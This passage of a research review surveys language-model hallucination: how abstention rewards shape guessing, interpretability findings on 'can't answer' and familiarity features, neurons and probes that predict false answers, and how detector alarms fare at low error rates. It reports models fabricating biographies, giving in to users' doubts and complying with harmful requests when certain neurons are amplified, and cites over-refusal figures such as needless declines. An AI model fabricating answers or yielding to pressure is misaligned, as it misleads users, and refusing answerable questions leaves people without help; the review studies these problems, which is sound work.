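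Training the same models with different rewards provides direct evidence. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models by reinforcement learning, once with a right-or-wrong reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else) and once with a three-way reward (+1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong). The method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Under the right-or-wrong reward, a wrong answer and an abstention get the same score, so training cannot favour abstaining over answering wrongly. The table shows results as percentages of all questions, averaged over four question sets, for models without access to documents.

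| Training | Llama-3.1-8B wrong | Llama-3.1-8B correct | Qwen2.5-7B wrong | Qwen2.5-7B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.1 | 32.1 | 61.4 | 22.7 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3 | 36.7 | 70.6 | 28.6 |
| Three-way reward | 20.5 | 31.0 | 12.9 | 18.6 |

This strongly supports the grading argument. The right-or-wrong reward increased hallucination in both models and nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward removed about seven wrong answers for each correct answer lost in Llama, and about six in Qwen. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. *KARL* (2026) adapts the reward to the model's knowledge, and on one question set it reduced Llama's hallucination rate by 38.6% while raising accuracy by 4.0%.

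However, models trained this way do not behave like ideal test-takers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave an expression of uncertainty the same credit as a correct answer. A model could guarantee full marks by declining every question, yet the trained model answered 44.8% of the questions in one set and 72.5% in another. Its training kept it close to the starting model, and the easiest way to increase its reward was to keep its confident answers and decline when it was doubtful.

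Training can also make a model decline questions it would get right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) accept the penalty rule for a rational agent but prove that training can fail to produce the intended behavior. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, whose size depends on a factor a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers at all. The factor is 0.25 when a is 50%, but only about 0.01 when a is 1%. If most answers lose points, training first lowers a on all questions, including those the model would get right. By then the factor is so small that the reward for those questions can barely raise a again. The usual safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, shrinks by the same factor.

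In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering some questions within ten training steps, even though it could still solve them. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty for wrong answers. If only one attempt in a group gives an answer and the rest abstain, GRPO's rescaling penalizes a wrong answer exactly as much as it rewards a right one, whatever the penalty was. A designer who sets a penalty of 3 so that the model answers only when it is more than 75% confident would then get a threshold of 50%.

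Che and colleagues' proofs cover simplified models that, unlike ordinary language models, separate the decision to answer from the answer's content. Collapse is also not universal, since Wei and colleagues' Llama model still answered about half its questions. As a fix, Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with a reward for accurate reports. After training, the system withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold.

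Evidence conflicts on how finely the reward controls abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained three models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. With these rewards, an ideal test-taker would answer only when more than 25%, 50% and 75% confident, respectively. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards.

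Zhang and colleagues also tried a method they call Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select. They trained each model with the right-or-wrong reward alone, then used a separate filter to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. The filtered models had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average than models trained with Wei and colleagues' three-way reward when both answered the same share of questions. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and the filter did slightly worse on the other two models.

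These results weaken the case that models must be trained to abstain, at least for small models and short factual questions. A model rewarded only for correct answers does guess, but a system built around it can still withhold those guesses. The best filter overall was a probe of the model's hidden states, so those states still carried information about which answers were wrong, even though the model was trained never to decline.

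## How does a model come to answer when it should decline?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, declining to answer seems to be the default, and features for familiar names and topics suppress it. If those features become active for a name whose details the model lacks, the model guesses instead of declining. Researchers have found similar familiarity signals in other models, but it is less clear how much hallucination these signals explain.

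### A default that familiar names suppress

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this mechanism using a stand-in for Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they could then trace how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final logits. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they checked their findings by changing the features' activity in Haiku itself.

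One example is Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not recognise. When Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball", because the name of a sport is a likely continuation. When a user instead asks which sport he plays, Haiku apologises and says it cannot find a record of him.

In the second case, features for sports raise the logits of sport names, but a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer" has a stronger effect and starts the apology. The "can't answer" features are on by default because they receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. The unfamiliar-name features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, since a general feature for first names helps to activate them.

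If the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate others that Lindsey and colleagues label "known entity" and "known answer". These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

Most of the interventions fitted this account. When Lindsey and colleagues increased the activity of the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But increasing the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They chose their published examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which their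 method gave a satisfying explanation, so the examples show that Haiku can work this way but not how often it does.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

Haiku declines when asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

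Several of the features that were active for Michael Jordan are also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibit the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these shared features strongly enough, Haiku declined. The shared features are probably responding to Karpathy's name, although the question is about his publications. Once Haiku starts to answer, a well-known paper in his field is a plausible guess.

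This mechanism could also explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested guessed more often about obscure real items than about invented ones.

Recent models still sometimes treat invented names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14–20% of invented names. These figures come from the models' answers, not their hidden states, so they do not show that the same circuit is responsible.

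### Familiarity features in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

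They then scored each sparse autoencoder feature by how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 as a detector of unknown entities. To exclude features that worked for only one type of entity, such as films, they selected those with the highest minimum score across the four types. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on two invented entities, "Michael Joordan" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

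To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a feature's direction *d* to the hidden state:

h_new = h + α · d

α sets the strength of the addition. The values used made the added vector about twice as long as the hidden state, so this was a large change. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction made it decline only slightly less often. Editing the model's weights so that nothing could write along the unknown-entity direction reduced how often it declined much more. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

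The unknown-entity direction also interferes with recall. Some attention heads copy facts about an entity to the position where the answer begins, and they attend less to unknown entities than to known ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the model's representation of a known entity, these heads attended less to that entity.

The researchers found the features in base models, but the same directions also changed how often the chat versions declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have connected declining to a familiarity signal that the base models already had.

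The effect is much larger in a newer model. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka calculated a familiarity direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the well-known ones. Pushing the hidden states towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of well-known athletes that the model declined to describe from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Pushing along random directions of the same length never produced a refusal in Polish, and strong pushes turned the text into nonsense. The test covers only athletes and one model, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from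 the same athletes used to test it, which may exaggerate the effect.

A model can have a familiarity signal and still never decline. Brzezinka also tested the largest models of three other families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3. Probes on their hidden states separated real from invented entities with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but none of the three declined in 1,600 answers. Even Gemma's response to unfamiliarity depends on the subject. It declined 52–64% of the time on real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% on cities.

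### Neurons that predict false answers

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds its own stored direction to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are more active when a model gives a false answer. They sampled ten answers to each question in a large trivia set, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it never declined and always got wrong.

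For each neuron, the researchers measured how large its contribution was relative to the whole block's output, averaged over the words that state the answer. As a control, they did the same for filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a probe to pick out the words of false answers, with a penalty that sets most of the probe's weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons". They make up less than 0.1% of all neurons in each of six models, and about one in 100,000 in some.

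The table compares the probe's accuracy, in percent, with that of a probe using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The questions about invented things are a harder test because both probes were trained only on trivia.

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
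| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

The H-neurons transferred well to invented things in five models, but in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt false statements from a supplied text, drop a correct answer when the user doubted it, and comply with harmful requests. Gao and colleagues call this tendency "over-compliance", meaning that the model satisfies a request even when doing so makes its answer untrue or unsafe. On this view, hallucination is one result of over-compliance.

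The evidence for over-compliance is suggestive but uneven, since some rates fell at intermediate factors. The test with false texts is also questionable, because a model that answers from the text is following its instructions. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined, so they selected H-neurons for distinguishing false answers from true ones, and only the interventions link these neurons to declining.

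*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) provides better evidence for a shared tendency. The researchers calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests from pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant phrase. For example, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its pair asks who wrote an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, adding or subtracting one of these directions in the middle layers also changed how often the model declined for the other two reasons, so the three directions share a component.

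The H-neurons appear to exist before post-training. Gao and colleagues applied their probes, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models, and the probes still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance. Post-training also changed these neurons' weights relatively little. Both findings fit the statistical account, in which guessing starts in pretraining.

A replication confirmed that such neurons predict false answers, but not that they are a distinct set. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. On Gemma, the AUC was 0.81 for trivia and 0.97 for biomedical questions, but only 0.63 for questions taken from web searches. Across the three question sets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with unselected ones, and no neuron was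 selected in all three. This is because the penalty tends to keep one neuron more or less arbitrarily when several carry nearly the same information.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached a similar conclusion about individual entries of the hidden state. When they selected the 20 most useful entries on different parts of the data, only 4 were the same each time.

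In the replication, switching off the H-neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model may have declined more often rather than made more false claims. Gao and colleagues conclude that suppressing these neurons alone is not enough to control hallucination.

### A misleading signal or a low threshold?

Suppose a model answers whenever its familiarity score for a subject exceeds a threshold. It may answer when it should decline because the score is wrong or because the threshold is too low. Only a wrong score is clearly a case of internal inconsistency, since it indicates that the model has an answer when it does not.

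| Question about | Familiarity score | Does the model have the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| A famous player | 9 | Yes |
| A well-known researcher | 6 | No |
| A minor player | 4 | Yes |
| An invented player | 1 | No |

With a threshold of 0, the model answers all four questions and gets two wrong. Raising the threshold to 2 removes the error about the invented player without losing any correct answers. Removing the error about the researcher takes a threshold of at least 6, but the model would then also decline the question about the minor player, which it can answer. Raising the threshold and counting the correct answers lost can therefore distinguish the two explanations. AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds.

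The Karpathy example fits either explanation. The "known answer" features were weaker for him than for Jordan, so a stricter threshold might have prevented the error. One example is not enough to tell whether it would also have blocked correct answers about moderately famous people.

Models differ in their thresholds for declining to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%. The threshold may not explain the whole gap, because Llama may also be better at telling which questions to decline. Caution also has a drawback, since Claude Sonnet 4 left 49.4% of the questions unanswered.

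No threshold on familiarity alone can prevent every error, because a model can recognize a name and still get facts about it wrong. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that the hidden states of Bielik models separated familiar from invented entities almost perfectly at every size. Yet the smallest model was reliable on none of 42 familiar athletes, and the largest on only 19.

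A model may have other information that could help it decline. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that predicted with an AUC of 0.73 whether the answer would be wrong. They excluded questions the model declined, so the feature was detecting uncertainty that had not stopped the model from answering.

The most direct test of the two explanations is by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, who studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions had no answer, for example because a necessary document was missing. Just before the first token of the reply, they calculated

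margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an admission of not knowing

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behaviour 97.6% of the time. On held-out questions, the margin was positive for 29.6% of the unanswerable questions and negative for 32.0% of the answerable ones. Since the models erred in both directions, moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Nguyen and colleagues saw this trade-off when they amplified, by up to three times, the parts of the model that favour declining. Wrongly answered questions fell to 19.7%, but wrongly declined ones rose to 41.5%.

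Because the hidden state is a running total, the margin can be split into contributions from each part of the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the contributions of the parts that most affected the decision, about 5% of the parts in a typical model. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the margin. Changing the threshold cannot raise an AUC, so the separate contributions contained information that was partly lost when the model added them together. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals, which fell to 12.7%. The network's overall accuracy of 81.4% implies that it still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

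This result suggests that the model combines its signals badly, rather than just having too low a threshold for answering. Opposing contributions are not enough to show inconsistency, because almost any sum of many parts includes both positive and negative ones. The stronger evidence is that a small network made better decisions by combining the contributions differently, although it had the advantage of training on labelled examples.

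Nguyen and colleagues also found that contributions towards answering build up in earlier layers, while those towards declining mostly come later and are often too weak to outweigh them. This seems to conflict with Haiku's default of declining, but the models and questions differ, and the margin counts only each part's direct effect on the logits. If a familiarity feature suppressed a "can't answer" feature, the effect would appear in the margin only as a weaker push towards declining.

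Their questions also don't cover errors like the one about Karpathy, where an answer exists but the model does not have it. Testing for such errors would require many questions about well-known people, some that the model can answer and some that it cannot.

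## Can a model's internal state reveal that its answer is wrong?

A model's internal state often reveals that its answer is wrong, but not for every kind of error. Probes trained on hidden states can usually pick out wrong answers, with AUCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95 on questions like those in the probes' training data. Probes do much worse when a model errs by recalling a real but irrelevant association, as Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper in his field. If a model is rarely wrong, most of the answers a probe flags can be correct, even when the probe has a high AUC.

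### Building and checking a probe

This line of work goes back to Azaria and Mitchell in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through two models, trained a small neural network on the hidden states from one layer, and tested it on a topic left out of its training.

Later researchers mostly probe answers that the model itself has written. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions with known answers, such as what the capital of Connecticut is, and let the models answer freely. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer, and discarded refusals.

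Labelling thousands of answers takes some care, since "America" may be right even if the reference answer is "United States". *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure for questions about a supplied passage. An answer passes if it contains the reference answer or scores at least 0.72 on a measure of how similar the two are in meaning. If the passage does not answer the question, the model passes by saying so. A second model, Mistral-7B, also labels each answer as supported by the passage or not. The probe trains on Mistral's labels, so its training data includes any mistakes Mistral makes.

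Researchers must next choose which hidden state to use. A 20-token answer from a 32-layer model has 640 of them, one for each token at each layer. Researchers usually train probes on many combinations of layer and token, and keep the one that works best on a validation set separate from the training and test data. If they chose the best of 640 on the test data, luck alone would inflate the score. The probe is usually a weighted sum of the state's entries, and researchers measure its AUC on answers it has not seen.

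A hidden state in a model of this size has about 4,000 entries, so with a few thousand examples a probe can find weights that fit almost any labels. One check is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and test it on unseen answers. The AUC should be 0.5, and a higher value would suggest a leak, such as the same question appearing in both the training and test data. Lee and colleagues got 0.500 ± 0.003 in this check.

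Shuffling cannot reveal whether a probe relies on something superficial, such as wrong answers being longer. To check this, researchers test how well the superficial property alone predicts wrong answers. In Lee and colleagues' data, length alone gave an AUC of at most 0.61, far below the AUCs of their probes.

### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad and colleagues found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which token's internal state it reads, and that probes worked best at the exact answer token. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that token is "Hartford", because most of the other words could change without making the answer wrong. The table gives AUCs for trivia questions, for WinoBias (which tests whom a pronoun refers to) and for mathematics. The last row uses the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens instead of a probe.

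| Signal | Mistral-7B trivia | Mistral-7B WinoBias | Mistral-7B maths | Llama-3-8B trivia | Llama-3-8B WinoBias | Llama-3-8B maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

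The advantage over the logit ranges from 0.04 for Llama on trivia to 0.39 for Mistral on WinoBias. In the first row, the model has not yet written anything, so a probe there can only estimate whether the model is likely to get the question right.

Probes transfer poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most of the AUCs were above 0.5, but the logits alone did about as well in most cases, so these AUCs may not reflect a general signal of truth. The probes did better than the logits mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense puzzles. The true transfer may be even weaker than the AUCs suggest, because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success, so an AUC of 0.3 became 0.7. Someone using a probe on a new task would not know to reverse it.

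Probes are also worse at identifying errors that a model makes consistently. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, grouped the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each group from the model's internal state for its single most likely answer. Probes for questions that drew more than ten different answers had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but probes for questions where the same wrong answer came up at least half the time had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.67.

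The researchers also used the probe to choose among the 30 answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups where the model did not favour the correct answer. For those questions, the hidden states contained information about which answer was right, even though the model did not usually give that answer.

### One signal from the question, another from the answer

A probe at the answer token could use two kinds of information. Attention may have carried details of the question to that token, so the state there reflects whether the question and answer fit. Or the answer alone may be enough, perhaps because a model tends to give certain names when it guesses. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for both, using 12 models and four sets of factual questions.

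In their first test, a knockout, the researchers blocked attention to key words in the question. For example, if the model answered "Columbia" to "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they set to zero the attention from later tokens to "South Carolina" and "capital" in every layer up to the one they were probing. If the probe's prediction flipped, they called the example question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. The probe's estimates changed substantially for question-anchored examples and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. This difference partly follows from using the knockout to define the groups, so the case for two separate signals depends on the later tests.

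In the patching test, the researchers kept correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with one from another question. "Columbia", for example, is wrong if the question is about Ohio, so a probe that relies on the question should change its prediction. The prediction flipped significantly more often in the question-anchored group. Replacing random words had much less effect, so garbling the question does not explain the flips on its own.

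For the last test, they deleted the question and ran only the answer through the model. The probe's estimates shifted a lot for question-anchored cases and stayed almost the same for answer-anchored ones. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the groups are real.

Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. For obscure subjects, then, the probe's output depends mostly on the text of the answer. Another model could process the same text, so it is doubtful that the signal always reflects a model's private knowledge of its own uncertainty. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a probe on the hidden states of a separate "observer" model can detect hallucinations in text that other models wrote. Leaving one of those models out of the probe's training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02. The experiment did not include probes on the hidden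 states of the models that wrote the text, which may contain information that the observer's lack.

### Are simple probes enough?

Some researchers have built much more elaborate probes than a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues argue that the extra complexity gains almost nothing, because most of the signal is a difference between two averages:

δ = average state for false answers − average state for true answers

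A new answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state and δ, which is the average state for false answers minus the average for true ones. Suppose the false average is (3, 2) and the true average is (1, 2), so δ is (2, 0). The false average scores 6 and the true average scores 2. A new answer with state (2.5, 1) scores 5, which is closer to 6 than to 2, so the answer is probably false.

Across three models and three datasets, this one direction gave an average AUC of 0.834. An ordinary linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights reached 0.952. None of the alternative designs the researchers tried on the same data did better, and switching to a small neural network changed the AUC by at most 0.002.

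Removing δ from every hidden state lowered the AUC to 0.499. In the example above, this removal erases the first entry, which leaves true and false answers with the same average. A linear probe cannot learn to separate two groups with the same average, so it would have failed however complicated the original signal was. The drop therefore doesn't show that δ is the whole signal. The better evidence that the signal is simple is that the neural network detected no further signal.

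A more serious limitation is that the true and false answers came ready-made with the datasets. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues applied the direction they had found using these answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote itself. The AUC was 0.477, no better than guessing, so they limit their claims to ready-made answers.

Ready-made pairs of answers can also distort comparisons between methods. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for linear probes, but no higher than 0.541 for methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree. Aiersilan attributes the gap to the test design. If a dataset supplies one true and one false answer to the same question, the spread of the model's own answers is the same for both, so measuring that spread cannot distinguish the true answer from the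 false one.

The wording of ready-made answers can even reveal their labels. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) scored answers from the popular HaluEval dataset using only the words in them, without running a language model, and got an AUC of 0.98. They then compared 22 detection methods on two datasets whose prompts do not contain the answers. On HaluBench, which mixes questions from several fields, two linear probes reached about 0.91, while methods that need no labelled examples were near chance. On RAGTruth, where experts had marked claims that a supplied document does not support, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The test portion had only about 100 RAGTruth answers, enough to detect a strong signal but not necessarily a weak one.

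When models write their own answers, more elaborate probes do seem to help. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe whose confidence has to fall as they add noise to the hidden state. It beat a standard probe in 15 of 16 model-dataset combinations, by up to 7.6 points on a measure related to AUC. Luo and colleagues used their two groups to adjust how strongly the answer attends to the question, which raised the AUC for Llama-3-8B from 0.70 to 0.79 on one set of questions.

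Some of these gains may come from weak baselines. Lee and colleagues raised the AUC of one competing simple probe from 0.889 to 0.921 just by strengthening the penalty on large weights. Tuning is less likely to explain a result from Yao, Feng and Xia (2026). *When Answers Stray from Questions* trained probes on general-knowledge questions and tested them on biomedical ones. A probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell scored 0.55 to 0.64, depending on the model. A probe that first removes the part of the answer's state that points in the same direction as the question's state scored 0.72 to 0.78.

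Sometimes a probe may not be needed. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a confidence score, the average probability a model gives to the tokens of its answer. On 500 trivia questions, the confidence score detected wrong answers better than the probes did in the five largest of the seven models. For Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was 0.752, against 0.671 for the probe.

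That contradicts Orgad and colleagues, whose probes beat every confidence measure they tried. The results may differ because Roy and colleagues probed only the first few positions of the reply, regardless of where the exact answer was, and had few training examples. Probes still had one advantage in both experiments because they could flag likely errors before the model had written a word, though at that point Roy and colleagues' probe for Qwen had an AUC of only 0.63.

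### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. For example, a model can use its strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly with "Chicago", and to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly with the same word. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland has recalled nothing about her.

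Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by giving LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 incomplete sentences built from a database of facts. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next token changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. They then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUCs.

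| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

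Every detector was far better at catching unassociated errors than associated ones. The answer's probability was useless for detecting associated errors, which means the models were about as confident in these mistakes as in correct answers.

Training a model to decline had the same limitation. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it would make an unassociated error and to keep its correct answers. On new examples, it declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the 28% only to 33%.

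These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model's hidden states contain a general signal of falsehood. Associated errors are still partly detectable, since an AUC of 0.69 is poor but well above chance. The paper's original title, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, therefore overstated the result.

The study's design may also exaggerate how hard associated errors are to detect. Cheang and colleagues selected these errors because the errors depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, which removes one difference a probe could have used. Their last-token probe also read the state at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the answer itself. A probe there might find more associated errors.

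A probe of a model's internal state probably would not find all of its errors. Orgad and colleagues' probes were poor at recognising errors that a model repeats in at least half its attempts, and a model is likely to repeat an error that is based on a strong association. The two experiments sorted errors by different criteria but had similar results. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, is also poor at detecting errors that a model often repeats.

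The finding also fits that of Luo and colleagues, whose probes relied on information from the question when the subject was well known. If that information mainly shows that the model has recalled something about the subject, the probe will tend to accept "Chicago" whether the question is about Obama's studies or his birth.

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but about 29% of its mistakes on the most popular subjects, because the model rarely had no information about those subjects. A test of mostly obscure subjects will therefore make a probe look better than it would be on everyday questions.

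### From a good AUC to a useful alarm

AUC does not depend on how common errors are, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it to compare datasets with different shares of wrong answers. But that share matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust an alarm.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 10% of correct ones. It monitors a model that gets 4% of its answers wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the results are:

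| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 128 alarms are right, or 25%. In symbols, with *c* for the share of errors caught, *f* for the share of correct answers flagged, and *w* for the share of answers that are wrong,

share of alarms that are right = c·w / (c·w + f·(1 − w)) = 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096) = 0.25

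If 40% of the answers were wrong, 84% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and in such a test 89% of its alarms would be correct. As a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the alarms are false, even if the detector still flags the same percentages of right and wrong answers. When 4% of answers are wrong, the detector would have to flag only 3.3% of correct answers, instead of 10%, for half of its alarms to be correct.

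Yao and colleagues' results may show this effect. They also report F1, which combines the share of target cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are right. On Qwen3-14B, the probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell had an AUC of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.79 on another, but its F1 was 29% on the first and 79% on the second, probably because target cases were much rarer in the first.

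An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful, depending on how the system responds to it. If each alarm triggers a web search, 128 searches catch 32 errors, and only 0.9% of the unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 4% of all answers. If each alarm makes the model decline to answer, users lose three correct answers for every error they avoid.

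## Why does a model give a wrong answer when the right one can be read inside it?

The usual reason is that the readout gives another token a higher score. Decoding a middle layer can reveal the right answer while the model's support for it is still too weak for the model to select it. If researchers raise that support to the level typical of successful answers, the model usually picks the right first token, but it gets the full answer right only about a third of the time.

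### Reading is easier than writing

Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Each model failed on roughly 350 to 425 of them. For every failure, they checked whether the first token of the correct answer could be read in the middle layers, even when compared with decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same type.

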